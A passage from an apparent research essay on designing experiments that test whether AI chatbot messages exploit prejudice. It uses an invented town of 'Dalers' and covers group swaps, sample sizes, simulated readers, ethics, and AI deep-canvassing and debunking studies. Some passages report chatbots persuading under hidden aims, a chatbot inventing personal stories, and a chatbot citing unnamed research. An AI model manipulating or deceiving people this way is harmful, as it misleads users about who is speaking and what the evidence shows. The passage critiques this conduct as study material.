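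In *What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?*, Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008) made this kind of swap with real groups. They showed white American adults from a nationally representative panel a mock *New York Times* report that stressed either the costs of immigration, such as lower wages, or its benefits, such as higher tax revenue. The report featured either Jose Sanchez from Mexico or Nikolai Vandinsky from Russia, and the photographs differed only in the men's heads. Judges had rated the two faces as very different in apparent ethnicity but similar in how wealthy, friendly and law-abiding the men looked. The study had 354 participants, including a control group that read about mobile phones and car crashes instead.

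Stressing costs instead of benefits raised opposition to immigration more than twice as much when the report featured the Mexican man as when it featured the Russian man. Participants could also ask to have an email sent to Congress in their name supporting a cut in immigration. Over 45 percent did so after reading the report that featured the Mexican man and stressed costs, compared with about 26 percent after reading the one that featured him and stressed benefits, and 31 percent in the control group. When the report featured the Russian man, stressing costs instead of benefits made no difference to how many participants requested the email.

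The report on costs made people more likely to think immigration harmful, and the man's origin made no significant difference to this. But stressing costs raised anxiety about immigration by 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 9 when the man was Mexican, and by about a sixth as much when he was Russian. When Brader and colleagues adjusted for anxiety, the effect of the man's origin on opinions and emails shrank considerably, but adjusting for beliefs about harm hardly changed it. They conclude that his origin affected people by making them anxious, not by convincing them that immigration was more harmful.

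The evidence that the group mattered is stronger than the evidence about anxiety. The researchers randomised the man and the slant of the news but couldn't randomise how anxious people felt. Someone who turned against immigration for another reason may have reported more anxiety as a result. The anxiety scale also included a question about anger, and the researchers accept that it may have measured negative feeling in general.

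A second experiment, with 220 white participants, suggests that the accusation also had to fit the stereotype of the group. Every report on immigration now stressed costs, but some described the immigrants as low-skilled and others as high-skilled. When the report featured the Latino man, 24 percent emailed Congress after the low-skilled version and 11 percent after the high-skilled one. When it featured a man called Nicholas Van Dyke, the figures were 16 and 21 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In the town, attacking Dalers for wrecking flats might work where attacking them for buying up villas would fail, so a swap should include more than one accusation.

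Brader and colleagues didn't test whether prejudiced participants reacted more strongly, and they warn against assuming that they did. Another reminder may not make someone feel worse about a group they already dislike. Fear can also affect people without much prejudice. Banks (2016) found in American election surveys that fear unrelated to race or ethnicity increased opposition to immigration among white people without strong feelings about out-groups. A group swap therefore also needs the moderation test. Valentino, Brader and Jardina predict in *Immigration Opposition Among U.S. Whites* that feelings about the particular group in the news should matter more than a general dislike of outsiders, which is a reason to ask residents about Dalers specifically.

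### What else a name tells the reader

Residents could respond differently to Dalers and Norlings for reasons other than prejudice. If 2,000 Dalers come to the town each year but only 50 Norlings do, a resident who likes both groups equally would have a good reason to prefer a cap on Dalers, because it would free more flats.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that a swap has to meet. Let Z be the version a reader receives, 0 or 1, and let B be the reader's beliefs about everything the researchers want to hold constant. For every reader i, the experiment needs

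Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0)

A resident of the town should believe the same things about the number of workers, their wages and the housing market whichever group the message names. If these beliefs change with the group, the effect of swapping groups may differ in size or direction from the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Attempts to isolate the effect of one feature of a text can easily fail, because changing that feature can also change what readers assume about others. Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and described it as either a democracy or not. They then asked about ten other features of the country, mostly as they had been ten years earlier. When the description was basic, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. Readers assumed, for example, that the democracy was richer and more likely to be an American ally. Asking them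 to treat the case as abstract made little difference. Specifying the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on others, such as religion.

The best remedy was a story in which luck determined the kind of government. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president survived. Readers had less reason to infer anything else about the country, and their other beliefs about it differed much less between versions.

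Group membership is harder to present as luck. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment by Christopher DeSante in which a welfare applicant's name, such as Emily or Latoya, suggests her race. Adding an assessment of the applicant's work removed many of the differences in what people assumed about her, but they still made different assumptions, depending on her name, about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. The researchers therefore advise caution in treating the remaining discrimination as proof of racial hostility.

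For the town, researchers could state the same number of workers, wages and length of stay in both versions, then ask residents what else they assumed. They could also say that officials drew lots to decide which region's workers would come this year. Residents would then have no reason to think the housing market differed between the versions, but they could still make assumptions about the workers.

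Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some participants a piece of information and withholding it from others. Researchers could tell half of the residents that Dalers and Norlings leave their flats in equally good condition. If the gap between the two groups shrank, beliefs about damage would probably account for part of it. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this requires a similar assumption, that the new information does not change other relevant beliefs.

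Holding constant the belief that Dalers wreck flats has the same drawback as adjusting for that belief in the moderation test, so it seems best to run the swap both with and without information about damage.

The problem is less serious when researchers only cut the hostile passage, because both versions are still about Dalers. Cutting is therefore the better main test, and researchers can use the swap to check whether the target matters.

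### Conversations need random assignment too

Researchers can label the hostile conversations afterwards and compare them with the rest, as Google DeepMind did with othering. This comparison can mislead them because a chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to.

In an invented example, a chatbot talks with 100 residents, 50 of whom dislike Dalers. Whatever the chatbot writes, those 50 shift by 10 points and the other 50 shift by 4, so hostile content has no effect. But residents who dislike Dalers tend to raise the subject, so the chatbot produces hostile content in 40 of their conversations and only 10 of the others. The average shift is then 8.8 points in hostile conversations and 5.2 points in the rest, so hostile content appears to add 3.6 points.

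Researchers could fix the problem in this example by comparing residents with the same level of prejudice, but they couldn't account for everything that happens during a conversation, such as a resident starting to lose interest or asking a hard question.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate persuasive messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in the paper's own 32 conversations and in 750 from an earlier study. The researchers rightly call this analysis correlational. People may dislike such appeals, or the chatbot may have cited experts when its other arguments were failing.

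Labels for manipulation may also be poor guides to how much people's beliefs change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, such as encouraging them to spend money. They then scored the transcripts with nine automated ratings from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, at just 0.14.

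Researchers could instead randomise the content. At a set point in each conversation, the system could generate two replies that make the same case, one with an attack on Dalers and one without, and send one at random. Up to that point, the two groups' conversations would be alike on average. Researchers could then ask for the resident's opinion immediately, as Moore and colleagues did after every chatbot message, although repeated questions may affect the answers.

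Researchers could also randomise the chatbot's instructions. Suppose hostile content appears in 70 percent of conversations when the instructions call for it and in 10 percent when they forbid it, and average support for the cap differs by 3 points between the two groups. Dividing 3 by 0.6, the difference in how often hostile content appears, gives an effect of 5 points in the conversations where the instructions determined whether it appeared. This estimate is valid only if the instructions changed nothing else that affects support, such as how many rent figures the chatbot gave.

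### How many people the test needs

An experiment large enough to measure the average effect of a hostile passage may be far too small to show whether prejudice changes that effect. Suppose N residents take part, half read the passage, half of each group dislike Dalers, and support for the cap has a standard deviation of σ. The standard errors, which measure how far estimates typically miss through chance, are

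average effect of the passage: 2σ / √N

difference in effect between the two kinds of resident (δ): 4σ / √N

Each kind of resident makes up half the sample, so the standard error of the passage's estimated effect on them is √2 times as large as it would be for the full sample. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so the standard error of δ is twice that of the average effect. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, researchers need four times as many people to detect a δ as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as many if δ is half as large. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains this reasoning in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

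With a standard deviation of 25 points, the numbers for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result are roughly as follows.

| What researchers want to detect | Participants |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 3 points | 2,200 |
| δ of 3 points | 8,700 |
| δ of 1.5 points | 35,000 |

If δ were 1.5 points, a study with only 2,200 people would have about one chance in ten of detecting it. Any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 2.8 times the true value, because smaller estimates wouldn't reach significance.

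The rule depends on δ being small compared with the average effect. In the example at the start of this section, the passage adds 8 points for some residents and subtracts 2 for others, so δ is 10 and about 800 people would be enough. But a whole persuasive conversation had an effect of roughly 10 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so planning for a difference that large would be unwise.

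Uneven groups require a larger sample. If 30 percent of residents dislike Dalers, the experiment needs about a fifth more people than with equal halves, and if only 10 percent do, it needs nearly three times as many. Testing whether δ changes when the message names Norlings doubles the standard error again. Researchers can reduce the required sample by asking for everyone's opinion of the cap beforehand. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer would cut the sample by almost two-thirds.

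Small experiments also make it more likely that researchers will make a mistake that Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes as very common. They find a significant effect in one group but not in the other, and conclude that the effects differ without testing the difference. Brader and colleagues' results show why that test is needed. Stressing costs significantly raised opposition to immigration with the Mexican man but not with the Russian one, yet the difference between those effects fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). Their result for emails to Congress met that standard (p = 0.02).

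### Can simulated readers replace people?

Nobody seems to have run the full moderation test on AI messages. Shen and colleagues list 14 earlier datasets and benchmarks on persuasion and manipulation and describe none of them as measuring prejudice.

Simulation could fill the gap, but only if simulated residents change their minds as real ones do. A researcher could tell a language model to answer as a 52-year-old renter who dislikes Dalers, and could create thousands of such residents in an afternoon without exposing any real person to the passage.

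Shen and colleagues gave four models the conversation transcripts and each person's initial rating of a belief from 0 to 100, and asked them to predict the final rating. Predicted and actual change had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The predictions missed by 14 to 17 points on average. Adding each person's demographic details and personality scores gave no consistent improvement. Those details didn't include prejudice, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to simulate how a personal attitude affects persuasion.

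Models did worse in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), which used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies without knowing which reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and which hadn't. Their agreement with the original posters ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed with one another more than with people, so averaging their judgments wouldn't remove their shared errors.

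Replies that relied only on emotion changed 42 percent of posters' minds, but the models predicted 24 percent. The data contained only about 60 such replies, so the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, simulated residents might react too little to a passage that persuades through contempt.

In other cases, simulated people are too easy to persuade. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulated audiences shifted more when a persuader just repeated that a claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the point. They built an alternative that tracks a set of connected beliefs and updates them using probabilities. It resisted bare repetition, and a language model judging the conversations rated it about as human-like as real participants. But it predicted the beliefs of 76 people only slightly better than the ordinary simulations did. It also leaves out how people react to threats to their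 identity, which could matter for hostile messages.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) is the closest check on group hostility. It used the America in One Room poll, whose participants rated statements about their political opponents, such as that their opponents weren't thinking clearly. The researchers gave models the party, age, race and other details of the 526 participants, though three of the models received details for only 100. The models answered as each participant before and after reading balanced briefing materials.

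| | Average change in hostility on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile to their opponents, while the real participants became less so. Hostility also fell in three other models, but by five to seven times as much as it did among the real participants. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the real participants also deliberated for a weekend, while the models only read briefings. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility in GPT-5.1 and Gemini fell by 0.75, and real residents are unlikely to react that way to such articles.

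None of these studies validated simulated prejudice. Wali and Tayyab measured hostility towards a political party after balanced information, which is very different from measuring how someone who dislikes an ethnic group responds to a message attacking it. The simulation could also be circular, because a model told to play someone who dislikes Dalers may approve of the hostile passage simply because such a character would. It would then produce a large δ whether or not real people behave that way.

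Simulated readers may still be useful for finding confusing sentences or checking whether an edit changed more than intended. Google DeepMind's simulated conversations ranked its test conditions correctly but overstated how often cues appeared. Simulation might therefore also help researchers choose which messages to test on people, but it can't yet provide a reliable estimate of δ.

### Exposing people to hostile messages

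In an experiment with 35,000 residents, about 17,500 would read an attack on their neighbours. A much smaller experiment would expose fewer people, but it would also be hard to justify because researchers might learn nothing from it.

The test needs a real group. Participants would have no existing dislike of an invented group such as the Dalers, so researchers would have no prejudice to measure beforehand and would first have to create some. But members of a real group could suffer if participants came away more hostile, and those members would have had no chance to refuse.

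Recent studies of AI persuasion offer some precedents. Shen and colleagues got an ethics board's approval for the deception in their experiment, avoided extreme subjects, and told participants about the hidden aim afterwards. Moore and colleagues warned people that the discussion might be contentious, let them stop at any time, and told them afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

Telling participants that the study is about prejudice would probably change their answers. Researchers could instead warn everyone, before random assignment, that they may read offensive political material. Some people would leave, perhaps including those the material would hurt most, but their leaving would affect all the groups equally.

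Debriefing should come immediately after the last question, explain why the researchers used the passage, and correct any false claims in it. Corrections worked well in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, but contempt isn't a factual claim. A resident may accept that Dalers don't wreck flats and still like them less than before. Researchers should therefore measure feelings towards the group again after the debriefing and some weeks later, and compare people who read the passage with people who didn't, because a remaining gap would mean the debriefing hadn't undone the harm.

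Researchers can also limit the harm in advance. The passage doesn't need to be harsher than material already in circulation, and the experiment can stop early if the answer becomes clear. It shouldn't take place just before a real vote on the same policy.

Publishing the results also carries a risk, because a campaign could use a list of the most effective attacks. Researchers could publish the design and the estimates but share the strongest passages only with other researchers who ask, though this would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

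## Would the same tests condemn appeals that reduce prejudice?

Suppose opponents of the permit cap have a chatbot too. It asks residents whether they have ever worked far from their families, then tells them about a Daler who sees her children for two months a year. Some residents who disliked Dalers now dislike them less and vote against the cap. Like the hostile passage, this conversation influences residents through their feelings about a group, and it contains no evidence about rents.

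If a test forbids every appeal to feelings about groups, this conversation would fail it, as would many of the methods researchers use to make people less hostile. To allow the conversation, we would need a reason other than approval of the result. Several experiments have used AI to reduce prejudice, some mainly with facts and others mainly with stories, so they also offer evidence on whether facts affect prejudice at all.

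### Conversations that rely on facts

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on antisemitism. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans, half of those they surveyed, who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false. These participants explained in their own words what they believed and why. Some then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to talk them out of it and to focus on facts instead of scolding. A control group discussed working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

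The model's arguments were specific. In examples from Rand's talk *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, it answered the claim that Jewish groups are engineering American immigration by pointing out that the biggest immigration lobbies represent businesses, such as farms and technology companies.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell 13 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group, and 9 points relative to the group that received only the warning. The warning made it obvious what the researchers wanted to hear, so a wish to please them can't easily explain the 9-point difference.

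Feelings towards Jews hardly changed on average. But among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, the debunking conversation raised favourability by about 7 points out of 100 relative to the control group. ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), a press release from the organisation that supported the study, quotes Rand saying the model typically doesn't rely on emotional appeals or empathy exercises. So at least some hostility seems to rest on beliefs that evidence can change.

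It is less clear how long the change in feelings lasted. About five weeks later, 896 participants answered another survey. Rabb and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the immediate change remained, both in beliefs and in the feelings of the initially hostile participants. But this estimate compares people whose views had moved a lot with people whose views had moved little, and the researchers couldn't randomise how much someone's views moved. When they compared the randomised groups directly, the effect on beliefs remained, but the effect on hostile participants' feelings was no longer statistically significant. That effect may have faded, or the study may have had too few hostile participants to detect it. The conversation was also somewhat less effective at changing the beliefs of the most antisemitic participants.

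Nobody in this experiment had an equally long conversation about Jews without the facts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts. *Just the facts* comes closer, though it concerned conspiracy theories in general. It tested eight versions of a debunking conversation on 1,297 people. The conversation still worked when the model was brief, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The conversation had no effect when the model had to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

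Some facts do much less. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants there are, but correcting the number did little to change attitudes in four survey experiments by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*. In *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal report more promising results from telling people about immigrants' characteristics as well. This makes sense if people's dislike depends more on what they think immigrants are like than on how many they think there are. A resident who believes that Dalers wreck flats won't think better of them after learning that there are 2,000 of them, not 5,000.

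Even a relevant correction can fail. According to CGO's *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, people reinterpret new information to justify their existing attitudes, for instance by changing which characteristics they consider acceptable. A resident who learns that Dalers look after their flats might object to their noise instead. That resident's prejudice seems to motivate their objections more than it serves as a premise for them, so they look for another reason when one is removed.

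### Conversations that rely on stories

In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter, in which they exchange personal stories and the voter considers someone else's point of view. The political scientist David Broockman and a colleague tested the method in three field experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters. Because the method needs many trained people, researchers have tried using AI instead.

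In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to a deep-canvassing conversation with a language model or a similar conversation about smartphones. Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the canvassed group would be less prejudiced than about 55 percent of the control group. Support for pro-immigration policies rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. An earlier summary, *Deep canvassing using AI*, put the remaining effects at 30 to 40 percent of their original size.

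One pattern in the transcripts predicted change better than anything else. The model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the model then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information didn't predict change. This is suggestive, but the pattern could occur only with people who had no experience of immigration, and their opinions may have been easier to shift whatever the model said next.

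Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined deep canvassing with moral reframing. They gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire about their moral values, then had GPT-4o talk to half of them about transgender rights in terms of those values. The other half had no conversation. After about six exchanges, warmth towards transgender people was roughly 4 points higher out of 100, and people were more willing to take actions such as signing a petition. A week later, none of the effects was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out.

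Dropout also weakens the evidence for an immediate effect. About 12 percent of the people assigned to the chatbot left before the end, compared with 1.5 percent of the others, and those who left may have been the ones it annoyed. Under the worst assumptions about them, the effect on warmth could be zero, though the effect on willingness to act would still be positive. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler chatbot that sent prewritten messages about transgender people. The estimates were positive, but dropout was again uneven, so they don't rule out zero effect.

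The tailoring in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment was less consistent than the design suggests. According to a second model's coding of 1,315 of the conversations, GPT-4o stressed fairness most in about nine out of ten, including with people who cared more about loyalty or authority. Participants warmed more when the chatbot's emphasis matched their own values. But the researchers didn't randomise whether the values matched or include a group that received a generic argument, so the values may have mattered less than having a conversation at all.

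### Facts or empathy?

In these experiments, facts worked against conspiracy theories, and stories worked against prejudice towards immigrants. This may be because a conspiracy theory makes specific claims that facts can refute, while someone who has never met an immigrant and feels vaguely cold towards them may hold no particular false belief to correct. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive facts or stories aimed at the same prejudice, which none of these experiments did.

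In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 Democrats and Republicans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party. Before the conversation, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying green products. Afterwards, participants had more accurate beliefs about the other side and felt 4 points warmer towards it. The increase in warmth was largest among participants whose beliefs had improved most.

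The researchers conclude that these chatbots differed from the control chatbots more in information than in friendliness. But the control chatbots debated cats and dogs and could hardly have taught anyone about Republicans, so the comparison is limited evidence that information created the warmth. The link between accuracy and warmth is better evidence that facts mattered, though it is still a correlation. In a later experiment with 1,104 Democrats, most of the warmth had faded within a week.

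### Can AI harden attitudes as easily?

Letting AI appeal to people's feelings would be less risky if it could soften attitudes towards a group but not harden them. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tested both effects in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, analysing the responses of 658 white Americans who weren't Latine (of Latin American origin). GPT-4o argued to some participants that Latine immigrants and other Americans share one identity, to others that immigrants can be both Latine and American, and to a third set that Latine immigrants and other Americans are separate groups whose differences cause conflict. A control group discussed technology.

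Both inclusive conversations made participants less inclined to see Latine immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the divisive conversation had no effect on this. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that a single conversation may be better at weakening boundaries between groups than at building them. None of the conversations changed how many people signed up for emails from organisations that help immigrants. The study did not follow up with participants.

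The contrast between the inclusive and divisive conversations is weaker than it looks. The researchers excluded participants who couldn't say what their conversation had been about, which removed 35 percent of the shared-identity group and 25 percent of the dual-identity group, but only 8 percent of the divisive group and 2 percent of the control group. People who took in an inclusive message may also have been readier to accept it. By a rough calculation, the divisive conversation could still have had about half the effect of the inclusive ones. It also used arguments rather than emotional appeals, and the idea of a shared American identity still came up repeatedly.

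This study comes closest to the missing experiment on hostile AI messages, since it randomised divisive content and checked whether some people responded to it more than others. Political orientation made no clear difference. But the researchers didn't measure prejudice beforehand, so the average could hide a stronger response among the people most likely to welcome the divisive message.

In other experiments, the same method worked in both directions. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI-written character descriptions strengthened people's gender stereotypes when the descriptions matched those stereotypes and reversed them when they didn't. GPT-4o could also promote conspiracy theories about as well as it rebutted them when free to invent evidence, so it would be unwise to assume that AI can only make people kinder.

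### Running the tests

A test that counts othering would flag only the divisive conversation. A test that counts a wider range of manipulative cues might flag others too, because Google DeepMind's list of cues includes appeals to guilt, and an LLM judge could easily interpret a question about how much transgender people suffer as an appeal to guilt.

The moderation test gives the wrong answer if researchers are careless about what they measure. Suppose the story about the Daler mother has these invented effects on support for the cap:

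| | Without the story | With the story | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-prejudice residents | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| High-prejudice residents | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The gap between the two kinds of resident shrinks from 20 points to 12, so δ is −8. But researchers might measure agreement with the message, which here means opposition to the cap. Then δ would be +8, and the story would seem to exploit prejudice because it moved prejudiced residents most. The debunking conversations would have the same problem, since they improved feelings towards Jews mainly among people who started out hostile. A group swap could also mislead researchers, because residents already like Norlings, and a similar story about them would have little dislike to reduce.

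Messages should be judged by whether they increase or reduce the influence of prejudice. The hostile passage widened the gap between prejudiced and unprejudiced residents, and the story narrowed it. This is a reason to treat the two messages differently, whatever one's view of the cap.

A message can narrow the gap and still be unfair. A lie that flatters Dalers could do that, so the truth standard has to apply to kind messages as well as hostile ones. Some of these conversations look worse by that standard. Crabtree and colleagues told GPT-4o that it could build understanding with simulated personal stories. A human canvasser who talks about a transgender friend may have one, but a chatbot doesn't. In one of the paper's example conversations, the chatbot says, without naming a study, that research from institutions like Harvard and Johns Hopkins shows that strong protections for transgender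 people improve social order. The debunking model's arguments were uneven too. One was that Jews are less than 0.2 percent of the world's population, which is true but barely relevant to a theory about a few powerful people.

The invented stories are easy to avoid. Offer-Westort and colleagues' chatbot described other people's experiences in the third person, which a model can do honestly if the experiences are real.

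Factual debunking does well on something close to the disclosure test. In *Just the facts*, it still worked when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds. For stories, researchers could tell some participants that the model had made the story up and measure how much of the effect remained. True stories fare better when the test is comparison with a fair process. Deliberative polls on Roma and Aboriginal people shifted opinions more when members of those groups took part, and few people would call their presence manipulation. But participants in such polls also hear the other side, which the chatbot leaves out.

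### Judging the method and not the direction

The argument for judging both kinds of appeal by the same standard starts from a second true story, about a landlady whose Daler lodger wrecked her flat and left without paying. It is as moving as the story of the Daler mother, and each describes only one case. If it is unfair to use the landlady's story to turn residents against Dalers, it seems unfair to use the mother's story to win them over. Google DeepMind's idea of process harm also supports a single standard, because on that view manipulation wrongs a person whatever it leads them to believe.

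There is also a practical problem with allowing emotional pressure in a good cause. A developer writes one set of rules for users who disagree about politics, and this exception would let the developer decide which causes are good. Crabtree and colleagues cite scholars who regard persuasion for inclusion and tolerance as a "legitimate and even necessary democratic good". Yet their experiment also measured support for new laws, and the canvassing study measured support for pro-immigration policies. Someone can oppose a law without disliking the people it protects, and could reasonably object to a chatbot that treats their opposition as prejudice to be reduced.

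The best reply is to hold both stories to the same rule, that a story must support the claim it is used to make. One wrecked flat can't show that Dalers are bad tenants, so the rule can still condemn the hostile leaflet. The story of one separated family can show that the cap would hurt somebody, which is relevant to the vote and which residents may not have considered. If the campaign used the mother's story to suggest that Dalers are good tenants, it would be as weak as the landlady's. The landlady's story would be fair in an argument for a fund to compensate landlords.

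### Correcting a belief and using it

The case for judging the two kinds of appeal differently is that correcting a false belief about a group and using it are different methods, even if both change feelings. A campaign that uses the belief that Dalers wreck flats needs residents to go on believing it, while correcting the belief leaves them better able to judge later claims about Dalers, including unfavourable ones. Noggle's definition of manipulation supports this distinction, because under it manipulation involves making beliefs and emotions fit the facts worse, and undeserved contempt already fits them badly. Leaving the falsehood uncorrected also harms the Dalers, whereas residents have no obvious interest in keeping it.

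One objection is that each side thinks its beliefs are correct. This objection is weak when independent evidence can settle the question, as it can for most claims about who damaged which flats, but much stronger for questions of value, such as how many seasonal workers a town should admit. The asymmetry therefore gives a model good reason to correct a false claim about Dalers, but no special justification for campaigning against the cap.

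A harder objection is that stories may not correct any mistake. If information didn't predict change in the canvassing transcripts, participants may have come to feel differently without learning that they had been wrong. A true story about what a policy does to people could plausibly correct a failure of attention, by making listeners consider someone they had ignored. This defense is weaker when the model picks whichever story will move the listener most, because it would pick the same story whether or not the listener had overlooked anything.

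Researchers could test both arguments by measuring residents' prejudice and, some weeks later, using matched pairs of messages. One pair would be true facts, one favourable to Dalers and one unfavourable, and the other would be true stories matched in the same way. Afterwards, they could ask everyone factual questions about Dalers. If a favourable story left residents believing that Dalers never damage flats, it would have replaced one error with another, even if it made the town friendlier.
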